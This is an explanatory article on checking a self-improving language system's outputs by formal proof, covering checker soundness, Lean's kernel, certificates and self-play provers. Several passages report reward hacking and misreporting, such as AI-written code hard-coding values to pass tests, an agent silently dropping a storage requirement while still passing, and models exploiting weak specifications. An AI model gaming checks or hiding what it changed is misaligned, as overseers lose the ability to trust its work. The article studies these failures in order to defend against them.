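# Checking a self-improving language system's outputs by proof: what it requires and where it is possible

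## What it means to check an output by proof

A self-improving language system is a language model, or a group of software agents built on one, whose outputs become its training data, its tools or the code of its successor. Such a system has to decide which outputs to keep, and it usually relies on another model's judgement, a batch of tests or a vote among several attempts. Mathematics and parts of programming allow a stricter method, in which each output comes with a proof that it is correct and a fixed algorithm checks the proof step by step. The result of the check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof.

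### The loop, and what a wrong acceptance does to it

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a typical loop. In each round the current model writes eight solutions to every training problem, and a filter accepts or rejects each one. Fine-tuning, or further training, on the accepted solutions makes the model more likely to write text like them, and the resulting model starts the next round. This kind of loop is called expert iteration. Other systems leave the model unchanged and build on its code. In *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip, a data-compression program, to make it faster. After every change a machine checked a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, and the agents could not keep a change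 that broke the proof.

In ordinary use, a wrong answer often misleads only the person who asked for it, but in a self-improvement loop it also becomes a training example. Suppose a model reaches the correct final result, 45, in a solution that includes the line 9 × 5 = 50. A filter that checks only the final result keeps the solution, and the next model trains on the incorrect line.

More rounds of training do not remove the errors that the check accepts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) explains why formally. The training signal depends only on the check's verdicts, not on whether the outputs are correct, so each round works against the errors the check catches and leaves the others unchanged. Let q be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong at the start, and β the share of those wrong outputs that the check accepts. In the paper's theory,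 the error rate that reaches users settles at a floor of up to roughly q × β. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong at the start and the check misses 30% of those, the error rate could stay at about 6%. The floor is higher if accepted outputs are reused as training examples.

They also ran the loop on small, older models solving school mathematics problems. The error rate measured by the check stayed near 3% while the true rate moved between 14% and 32%. This was a single training run, and the model got worse because fine-tuning on corrections damaged it, so the experiment does not test the predicted floor. It shows, however, that an operator who looks only at the check's figures can miss a failure of that size.

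### Checks in order of strength

The weakest check is to ask the model whether its own answer is right. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a loop may amplify a model's systematic biases when the same model both generates and judges. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studies models that answer questions about medical images. Five rounds of self-checking led to the model accepting a wrong answer in 87.67% of the cases where its first answer was wrong. A repaired procedure reduced this to 42.72%.

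A trained judge is a learned model that scores or accepts outputs, with no guarantee that its verdicts are right. Using a different and stronger model than the one that wrote the answer helps, but one fixed judge that Rajput and colleagues tested missed between 12% and 55% of errors, depending on which model wrote the answers.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. A pass shows only that the program gives the right answers on those inputs.

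A certificate is extra data, supplied with an output, that lets a simple algorithm confirm the output is correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes how this works for ordinary software. A program takes an input x and returns an output y with a certificate, or "witness", w, and a separate checker examines all three. The check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer beforehand, as testing does, so it can run on every input. Each check covers only one output, while a full formal proof about a program covers every input the program may legally receive, including those nobody has tried.

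### Three tests and a postcondition

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) contrast tests with proof in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, using the example of a function that sorts a list. Their three tests check that [1,2,3] and the empty list come back unchanged and that [3,2,2,1] comes back as [1,2,2,3]. A program that returns [1,2,2,3] when given [3,2,2,1], and returns any other input unchanged, passes all three tests but leaves every other unsorted list unsorted.

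A person would be unlikely to write this program by accident, but training rewards any output that passes the tests. Leo de Moura, the creator of the proof software Lean, argued in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks. It contained hard-coded values that satisfied its test suite. Lorica reports that a coding agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data without saying so, and the database still passed its tests.

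The alternative is a specification, a precise formal statement of what an output must satisfy to count as correct. For a function, it consists of a precondition, which defines the legal inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the result. The postcondition Wilf and colleagues use for sorting in effect requires that whenever position i comes before position j, the item at i is no larger than the item at j. They work in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Verus accepts a program only with a proof that the postcondition holds for every possible list, so a program that has only memorised three answers would be rejected.

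But a program that discards its input and returns the empty list meets this postcondition, because an empty list is sorted. A full specification must also require the result to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The sorting example in *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) includes both clauses. Other tasks may need further conditions, such as that items keep their original relative order. A proof shows that a program meets its formal specification for all inputs instead of a few, but it doesn't show that the specification matches what somebody wanted. The lean-zip theorem, as de Moura printed it in February 2026, covers every input smaller than one gibibyte at every compression level, but it doesn't address whether the program is fast or secure.

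### Soundness and completeness

The checker is the fixed algorithm that accepts or rejects an output together with its proof or certificate. Two properties describe how good it is.

- Soundness: if the checker accepts an output with any proof whatever, the output meets the specification. Where a checker makes random choices, the requirement is that it accept a wrong output with at most a stated small probability.
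- Completeness: if an output meets the specification, there is some proof with which the checker accepts it.

Soundness or completeness alone is easy to get, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. In Wilf and colleagues' formulation, the accepted programs are a subset of the correct ones if the checker is sound, and the correct programs are a subset of the accepted ones if it is complete. A test suite is unsound by this definition. In their example, a program that should recognise prime numbers is tested only on the number 3, so an incorrect program that answers "yes" to 3 and "no" to everything else passes.

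For a self-improving system the two failures have very different prices. Incompleteness costs it some good examples. Unsoundness puts errors into the next model.

### A first example: 8051

Someone who claims that 8051 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, can offer the certificate "83 and 97". The checker multiplies them, gets 8051, and accepts. Vaughan Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, observed that one multiplication is enough for every composite number, and recalled how the mathematician Frank Cole used this at a meeting in 1903. Cole had spent "three years of Sundays" finding the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1. He convinced his audience within minutes, without speaking, by writing out 193707721 × 761838257287. Certificates are promising mostly because checking one can take far less work than finding it.

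The multiplication proves that 8051 is composite but not that 83 is prime, which matters if the specification asked for the *prime* factors. Multiplying two numbers cannot show that a number is prime, so Pratt needed another kind of certificate. His relies on the fact that n is prime exactly when there is a number x such that xⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n, while x raised to (n−1)/q does not for any prime q that divides n − 1.

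For n = 83, the number x = 2 works. Here n − 1 = 82 = 2 × 41, and the checker computes three remainders on division by 83: 2⁸² leaves 1, 2⁴¹ leaves 82, and 2² leaves 4. This assumes that 41 is prime, so the certificate must include a smaller certificate for 41. That one uses x = 6 and 40 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5, so it needs a certificate for 5, which uses x = 2. The chain ends at 2, which the checker accepts as prime without a certificate.

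The nested certificates are needed to prove that the claimed prime factors are prime. Without them, a dishonest prover could pass off 85, which is 5 × 17, as prime by offering x = 4 with the "prime factors" 6 and 14, whose product is 84. On division by 85, 4⁸⁴ leaves 1, while 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ both leave 16, as the test requires. A checker that didn't verify that 6 and 14 are prime would therefore certify 85 as prime. Omitting this one condition makes the whole checker unsound, and a system that searches hard for outputs the checker will accept may well find the omission.

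Pratt proved that his rules are sound and complete, and that a certificate for a prime p needs at most 4 log₂ p lines. For a prime of 300 digits, that is fewer than 4,000 lines. Wimmer and Noschinski later verified these results by machine in *Pratt's Primality Certificates* (2013). Producing a certificate can be hard, because the prover has to factor p − 1 and no fast general method is known for factoring large numbers.

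### What a proof assistant does

Proofs about programs or theorems can run to thousands of steps of many kinds. People and AI systems write them in a proof assistant, which is software that provides a formal language for statements and proofs and checks every step. Lean is the proof assistant that appears most often in work on AI. Translating an informal statement or argument into a formal language is called formalisation.

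The user first writes the statement, then either writes out the proof or calls tactics, small programs that search for the steps. Either way, the result must be a complete proof in a small core language. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, does the final check on this proof.

The kernel of a proof checker mechanically checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. Suppose a proof applies the rule "if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c" to two facts already proved, 3 ≤ 5 and 5 ≤ 9. The kernel confirms that both facts have the form the rule requires, with the same number in the middle, and derives 3 ≤ 9. If the second fact were 6 ≤ 9, the middle numbers would differ and the kernel would reject the proof, however persuasive the rest of it was. For a step that depends on calculation, such as 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel expands the definitions on both sides until they match. Finally, it compares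 the statement proved with the one the user wrote.

*What is the kernel?*, a guide to the small program that checks proofs in Lean, describes the principle behind its design, known as the de Bruijn criterion. Users need to trust only this program, the kernel, and can ignore any bug in the search for a proof. De Moura puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines. Lean's developers conclude that a bug in a tactic cannot threaten soundness, since the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. A language model can be treated as another untrusted search procedure. De Moura told Lorica, in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), that users can also export a finished proof as data and run it through several separate checkers, two of which have their own correctness proofs.

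Checking an output by proof still requires trusting the specification, axioms, checker, compiler and hardware. Together these form the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an acceptance to be reliable. *Trust*, from the same guide, reproduces Mario Carneiro's list of what must be trusted in Lean. The list includes the logic itself, the machine and its operating system, and the component that translates what the user typed into the core language. It includes the compiler only when someone wants to run the program as well as reason about it.

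The Lean reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the statement in a separate trusted file. A tool then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves the statement in the file. According to the manual, this procedure still assumes, among other things, that the kernel has no faults and that the person made no mistake in writing the statement.

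### Why the generator has to supply the proof

No checker can work out by itself, for every program and specification, whether the two match. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

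No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. Suppose one could. Given any program A and input i, we can write a program T that runs A on i and, if A stops, sorts the list T was given. T sorts correctly exactly when A stops on i, so the algorithm could be used to tell whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem does not rule out a checker that receives help. The generator can write the program and supply the reasons it works, so that the checker only has to verify them. Wilf and colleagues show this with a function that finds the largest number in a list. The program goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. Its author annotates the loop with an invariant: at every stage, the kept number is among those already seen, and none of those is larger. The checker confirms that the invariant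 holds at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that at the end of the list it implies the postcondition.

A rejected program may be wrong, or it may be correct but lack an annotation the proof needs. McConnell and colleagues note that a certificate checker can likewise reject a correct output because the witness is faulty. Because some rejected programs are correct, Wilf and colleagues fine-tune on accepted programs and do not penalise rejected ones. Better annotations allow many of these correct programs to be proved, but any fixed, sound set of axioms and rules leaves some correct programs without a proof.

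### Three requirements and four views

A proof check can keep errors out of a self-improving system if three requirements hold. The specification must capture what people want from the output. The checker and the rest of the trusted base must be sound, even when a capable system is searching for a way around them. The generator must be able to find proofs with reasonable resources, because the system can't learn from its outputs if none are accepted. Even then, the check provides correct data, which falls short of open-ended improvement. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the check was an exact interpreter for a small programming language, and training only made the model quicker to produce programs that the original model could already produce with enough attempts.

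There are four competing views on how far these requirements can be met. The first is that a proof checker should decide what the system learns from, because a sound checker lets no wrong output through, however many rounds the loop runs. Defenders of trained judges reply that most of what language systems write has no formal specification, so a learned model has to judge it, and effort should go into improving that model. The third approach uses interactive proofs and short certificates, which let a powerful but untrusted prover convince a much weaker checker. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents. The fourth view is that proof moves the judgement into the specification, where somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement means what it should.

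## The case for letting a proof checker decide what the system learns from

The model that writes the outputs can be wrong most of the time, provided that the checker never accepts a wrong output. A prover that fails 99 times in 100 still yields correct training data, only slowly. Rajput and colleagues derived an error floor of q × β, where q is the model's own error rate. A sound checker sets β to zero, so the floor is zero whatever the value of q.

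A proof checker can also grade attempts at problems that nobody has solved. The company Morph Labs made this argument in a post called "Verified Superintelligence", quoted in the newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Morph wrote of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, where an automatic score rewards good outputs: "They can only improve on problems where we can verify the (known) answers." Such training needs a reference solution for each mathematical problem and a test suite for each programming task. A proof checker needs only the formal statement of the problem, so a system can write its own problems and learn from them without human labels. Researchers call this self-play, after the programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves.

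Christian Szegedy, then Morph's chief scientist, works on autoformalisation, which is formalisation done by AI. According to the episode notes for the TWIML AI Podcast's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he regards it as a robust path to AI safety and a source of verified data for training models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with Lean proofs. Harmonic's Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim connect verifiable reasoning to safer software and safer superintelligent systems in The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*.

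A researcher who worked on the cryptographic tools Fiat Cryptography and CryptOpt extends the argument to programs in *Formal Verification the Ultimate Fitness Function*. The essay proposes including a proof of correctness in the fitness function of an evolutionary search, the score that determines which candidates the search keeps and varies. The search can then try drastic changes without risking correctness.

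### Propose, Solve, Verify

Wilf and colleagues tested the idea directly on Rust programs. In their system, a proposer writes specifications, and a solver writes programs and the annotations Verus needs to prove them correct. The system starts from a pool of seed specifications, and each round runs as follows.

1. The solver writes ten candidate programs for every specification in the pool, and Verus accepts or rejects each one.
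2. The share of accepted candidates, called the pass rate, determines a difficulty label. A specification is easy at 80% or more, medium from 20% up to 80%, hard below 20% but above zero, and "impossible" at zero. With ten candidates, "hard" means exactly one success.
3. Fine-tuning on the accepted programs, at most one per specification, produces the next solver. It starts from the original model every time, so the data carry over from round to round but the weights do not.
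4. The proposer receives twelve labelled specifications as examples, three from each band, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty. Its weights never change. It adapts because the examples in its prompt do.
5. The system discards duplicates and malformed specifications and adds the rest to the pool.

Wilf and colleagues deliberately kept the experiment small. The solver was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a coding model with 3 billion parameters, and the main run took about 24 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The seeds came from Dafny2Verus, a set of 274 problems translated from Dafny, another verification language. The system never trained on a human-written solution.

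They compared it with two alternatives. The first is AlphaVerus, a 2024 system by Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck whose translation method produced the seed problems. The version used for comparison shows a model fifty worked examples and does no training. The second, expert iteration, trains on accepted solutions as the full system does, but only for the seed problems. The table gives scores as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is accepted. MBPP and HumanEval are Verus versions of two common sets of programming exercises. For these columns, training used only Dafny2Verus and problems derived from it.

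| Method | Dafny2Verus, pass@1 | Dafny2Verus, pass@10 | MBPP, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus (prompting only) | 24.1% | 63.4% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Expert iteration | 34.5% | 63.4% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 65.6% | 80.1% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| The same, trained on unchecked solutions | 31.8% | 60.7% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Expert iteration beat AlphaVerus by ten points when each had one attempt per problem, but the two tied when each had ten. It seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Adding problems that the system proposed itself raised both the one-attempt and ten-attempt scores. The Dafny2Verus scores somewhat overstate the trained systems' ability, because those systems had practised on the same specifications, though without seeing solutions. The MBPP and HumanEval scores are a fairer measure of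 what the solver learned.

The bottom row shows the result of turning off the check on solutions, so that Wilf and colleagues trained on everything the solver wrote. Pass@1 on Dafny2Verus fell by about half, to slightly below the expert-iteration score, so the extra problems did not help without the check. Because this experiment compares a proof check only with no check, it does not show how much of the gain unit tests or a good trained judge would have kept.

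Two other changes did less harm. Pass@1 fell to 60.2% when the proposer's examples had no difficulty labels, and to 55.0% when the same examples stayed in its prompt throughout. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver passed 55% of its attempts at problems requested as easy and 36% at those requested as hard, and the two groups overlapped widely.

Raising the number of proposed problems from 4,000 to 32,000 per round lifted pass@1 on Dafny2Verus from 59.5% to 74.3%. With the total fixed at 1,000 new problems, five smaller rounds gave 42.3%, compared with 21.0% for one large round. This is good evidence that the feedback between solver and proposer matters, as well as the amount of data.

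### Why the solver learns only from acceptances

Many reinforcement-learning methods also use failures. In GRPO, a common one, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Wilf and colleagues avoided such methods because Verus also rejects correct programs that lack a necessary annotation, and GRPO would train the model to avoid those programs.

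They didn't run the comparison, so their work doesn't show how much harm the penalty would have done. The penalty need not prevent learning. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models with GRPO and related methods on Dafny, whose verifier is also incomplete. On a cleaned set of tasks, with several repair attempts allowed, the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

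The worry mostly disappears when the desired output is itself a proof. Text that Lean rejects is not a finished proof of the statement, even if its ideas are good, although a valid proof can still fail by exceeding a time limit. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) could therefore train a model on pairs of a better and a worse output. The model rewrites existing Lean proofs to make them shorter, more modular or less dependent on named lemmas. Some pairs match a valid, improved proof with a failure, and others rank two valid proofs. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger models of the same family.

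A sound way to learn from failure would be to prove that the output is wrong. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) generate statements about programs and have a separate system try to prove each statement or its negation. Lean's kernel checks both kinds of proof, so a refutation is as trustworthy as a proof of the statement, and an unresolved statement counts as neither proved nor refuted. They propose using these verdicts as training rewards but have not yet trained a model on them.

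### The same loop in mathematics

AlphaProof is the best-known system of this kind. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of the language model Gemini first translated about a million informal problems into Lean. A solver network then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on every one that was verified, which prepared it for harder problems. Searching for disproofs as well as proofs makes bad translations less of a problem, because if a mistranslated statement is false, AlphaProof can disprove it and still learn something correct.

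DeepMind also ran the loop during the 2024 Olympiad, on the system's own variations of the contest problems. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

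In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt a system of this type with open data and code, closely following AlphaProof's search. At each step, the network receives the remaining goals and suggests tactics. Lean runs them immediately, and the search discards any that fail. One tactic can split a goal into several, such as the base case and inductive step of an induction, which the search then handles separately. The network also estimates how much of the proof remains. A finished proof earns a reward of −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree, so shallower proofs score better.

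NanoProof chooses its practice problems much as Wilf and colleagues do. It gives less weight to theorems it has proved several times in a row and to those it has never proved, so it practices mostly on theorems at the edge of its ability. It proved 50.8% of miniF2F, a standard set of olympiad and undergraduate problems, within 16 attempts each, using less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. Kripner and Straka also found that the interface between their prover and Lean accepted some invalid proofs. A fault like this can let invalid proofs into training even when Lean's kernel is sound. They corrected the interface and recheck every proof as a standalone Lean file.

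Both of these systems practise mainly on problems that people wrote, and that supply runs out. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) report a run with the proof assistant Isabelle in which their prover made 2.5 million attempts at about 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, and 131 were correct. The checker picked out the correct attempts, but fine-tuning on so few had almost no effect. They wrote, "We need an algorithm that can run and self-improve indefinitely without more data."

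In response, they trained a second role, the conjecturer. It receives a theorem with its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a new statement related to both. In one example, the starting theorem was that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The conjecturer generalised it to (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The prover then tries each new statement 32 times. A statement can become a training example for the conjecturer only if the prover succeeds in one to eight of those attempts, with a proof that uses the lemma.

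Dong and Ma compared STP with expert iteration on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements. After generating 241 million proofs and 3.6 million conjectures, STP had proved 28.5% of the collection, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result with expert iteration. No prover could get close to 100%, because automatic translation left many of the statements unprovable. Dong and Ma inspected 20 unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable. From this they estimate that a perfect prover would prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection.

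### Correct solutions to worthless problems

A proof checker determines whether a solution is correct, but not whether the problem was worth posing. A system that writes its own problems could therefore fill its training data with correct solutions to pointless problems.

Propose, Solve, Verify has little protection against this. Wilf and colleagues screen each new specification by running Verus on it with the program body ignored, which establishes only that it is well formed. Just 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. A specification whose precondition no input can meet would also pass, and almost any program would then satisfy it. In Tan's first run with a model rewarded for acceptance, the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the model exploited weak specifications. Wilf and colleagues did not measure how many of their proposed problems were trivial, but the problems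 must have been of some use on average, since training on them gave more than double the MBPP score of expert iteration.

The trouble grows in longer runs. Dong and Ma expected this and added an elegance filter, which removes the 20% of conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of their statements. They also weight the rest to match the range of topics among the unproved theorems. Some odd conjectures still got through, including one that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1, though the remainder is always 0. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), a paper on another system for generating conjectures, reports that STP's conjectures still tend to cluster on a few topics.

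*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the decline over about 200 rounds. The conjecturer was rewarded for writing problems that the solver could solve only sometimes, and it came to make problems hard by giving them long, messy conclusions of the form "A or B or C". Such conclusions appear in fewer than 10% of the target problems, but their share of the generated problems eventually approached 100%. Solvable problems became more plentiful, but the solver learned less from them.

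Their remedy gives the conjecturer a particular unsolved problem and requires it to write a simpler one that would help solve it. A third copy of the model, the Guide, then scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score, which is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, the difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed.

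The Guide is a trained judge, but it decides only which problems to practise on, while Lean still decides which proofs are accepted. If the Guide misjudges a problem, the system wastes computing time and learns from a dull but correct proof. The best available reply to the objection about worthless problems seems to be that a fallible judge can be left to assess how interesting a problem is, because its mistakes don't put false mathematics into the training data.

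Bailey and colleagues' figures support the first part of the remedy more strongly than the second. Removing the Guide lowered the projected long-run share of solved problems from 67.1% to 65.5%, not much more than the projection's own variation of 1.1 points. Removing the unsolved problems as well left self-play no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, explain how a system can learn ever more theorems and remain narrow. They picture theorems as points in a network, with a link between two theorems if every prover of a given type would have nearly the same success rate on both. The conjecturer wanders from theorem to theorem along the links. For any finite set A of theorems, write ∂A for the links that lead out of it and deg(A) for the total number of links its members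 have. In the simplest case, the main condition is that some constant κ satisfies

κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

for every such set. In other words, no group of theorems is nearly cut off from the rest. Under this and some assumptions about how well provers generalise, the number of theorems the system can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The result is strong, but Chen and Li assume the condition and do not show that real mathematics satisfies it. They also point out that the growing collection of theorems could consist of ever more complicated arithmetic. They therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a fixed number of links of something the prover already knows. Two provers that know equally many theorems can score very differently on this measure if one knows only a single cluster and the other knows some theorems in several clusters.

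Some evidence suggests that a system can find valuable theorems without human examples. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that starts with only axioms and rules of inference and keeps the theorems that turn out to be useful in later proofs. It found tens of thousands of theorems and used them to prove benchmark problems written by people. A program can measure how useful a theorem is in later proofs, but taste is harder to measure. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of a good proof are proxies, which do not establish that the people who maintain proof libraries would prefer the results.

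### Levelling off, and staying within formal tasks

Self-play has delayed the plateau of expert iteration but has not ended it. Bailey and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter solver worked on a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. It eventually solved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model of the same series, though it had about 1,600 attempts at each problem over the run and the larger model had four. A better measure is the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Self-play solved almost 10% of these and was still making progress when the run ended, but the curve fitted to the whole run levels off at about two thirds of the 3,323 problems.

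Either the conjecturer or the solver can cause the plateau. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the conjecturer, the solver soon mastered the conjecturer's problems and ran out of useful ones. When they trained the solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its attempts became so alike that it solved each problem either always or never. The conjecturer then had no problems of medium difficulty to learn from, and the benefit of self-play vanished. They avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs, and only for problems it solved at most half the time. This is a second reason, unrelated to incompleteness, to learn only from proofs the checker accepts.

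Transfer to other tasks is uneven, even between similar sets of formal problems. When Wilf and colleagues raised the number of proposed problems from 4,000 to 32,000 per round, the model trained on Dafny2Verus improved from 21.8% to 32.0% on MBPP but barely changed on HumanEval, going from 14.4% to 14.3%. Some skill carried over to HumanEval, since the full system beat expert iteration there, but proposing more problems did not add to it. When the system practised on the HumanEval specifications themselves, proposing more problems raised pass@1 from 13.9% to 26.3%. Dong and Ma found modest transfer in mathematics, where including the self-generated conjectures in the final training added two to three points on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of college-level problems.

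All of these scores are for formally checked tasks, so they don't support the larger hope, present in Szegedy's programme, that practice on formal proofs will produce better scientists, or even better writers of ordinary code. Recent results show a strong effect in the other direction, with general ability improving formal proof. In early 2025 STP solved 8 of the 644 problems then in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate mathematics competition, with 3,200 attempts at each. In October 2026 Ganguly and colleagues solved 669 of 672 with Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5, without training it further. Specialised training still helps smaller models. In *OProver*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Lean's feedback, and it came first or second on all five benchmarks they report, against rivals with up to 671 billion parameters.

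Fable 5's proofs still counted only if Lean accepted them, so this result doesn't weaken the case for a sound check on outputs, but self-play on formal problems looks less promising as the main way to improve a system than it did in 2025. Bailey and colleagues doubt that even self-play needs exact checking, although their own experiment relied on Lean to judge every proof. They note that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check the answers imperfectly, and that learned verifiers for mathematics in ordinary language have improved fast enough that a similar loop could use them as they are.

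## The case for trained judges

Nobody has a postcondition for a fair summary of a meeting or for good advice to a patient, so a system that learned only from checked proofs would get no training signal on most of its work. Defenders of trained judges add that judging an output is often easier than producing one, and that a judge can improve along with the model it judges.

Specifications are scarce even in mathematics. Some open problems ask for an object that a short program can check, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the vast majority ask for a proof of a general statement. Somebody could write such a proof in Lean, though this may take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model settled it in 18 pages of prose, which a mathematician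 or another model can read. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the prose proof could cite.

### The generation-verification gap

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual argument that judging a solution is easier than writing one. A solution is a chain of deductions from the problem to the answer. The writer has to find a whole valid chain, while the judge only has to check that each step follows. Whether a particular model judges better than it writes has to be measured.

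Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a quantity to measure. Let J(f) be the average quality of the outputs of a model f, which for questions with right and wrong answers is the share it gets right. A verifier g scores the outputs, and a filter keeps those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that the filter brings:

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

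If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 52% of the answers that pass the filter are right, the gap is 12 percentage points. A gap of zero means the filter did no better than keeping answers at random. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance from a perfect score, because a model that is already 99% right can gain only one percentage point.

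On trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one point for every model, presumably because a model that can't produce the right answer can't recognise it either. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than solving one, yet on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models gained anything from filtering. One with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller models in the same family gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a given model to check.

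On mathematics questions, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model, at least for some ways of asking for a verdict. When Song and colleagues varied the generator and verifier separately, stronger verifiers widened the gap and stronger generators narrowed it, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. This is a difficulty for a self-improving system, whose generator is supposed to get stronger. When one model both generated and verified answers in a loop, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

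Later work differs on how capable a model must be to improve itself. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), small models often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when revising them, while models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with true labels. A 4-billion-parameter model used its own feedback to improve on logic puzzles with two or three characters, each a truth-teller or a liar, but the improvement did not extend to puzzles with six to eight characters. Other groups report self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the model family.

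### DeepSeekMath-V2

If the gap closes as the generator improves, the obvious remedy is to keep improving the verifier. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. They began by observing that models rewarded for correct final answers still write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs as valid.

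Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. For the first training data, mathematicians scored model-written proofs of contest problems. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

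A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier supplied the quality figures, so they are weak evidence that the invented faults went away.

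The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Without special training, it tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found faults. Its reward therefore combines the verifier's score for the proof, weighted 0.76, with the quality of the self-assessment, weighted 0.24. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that also gives it 0 and describes the faults accurately receives 0.24, while one that rates the proof as perfect receives nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

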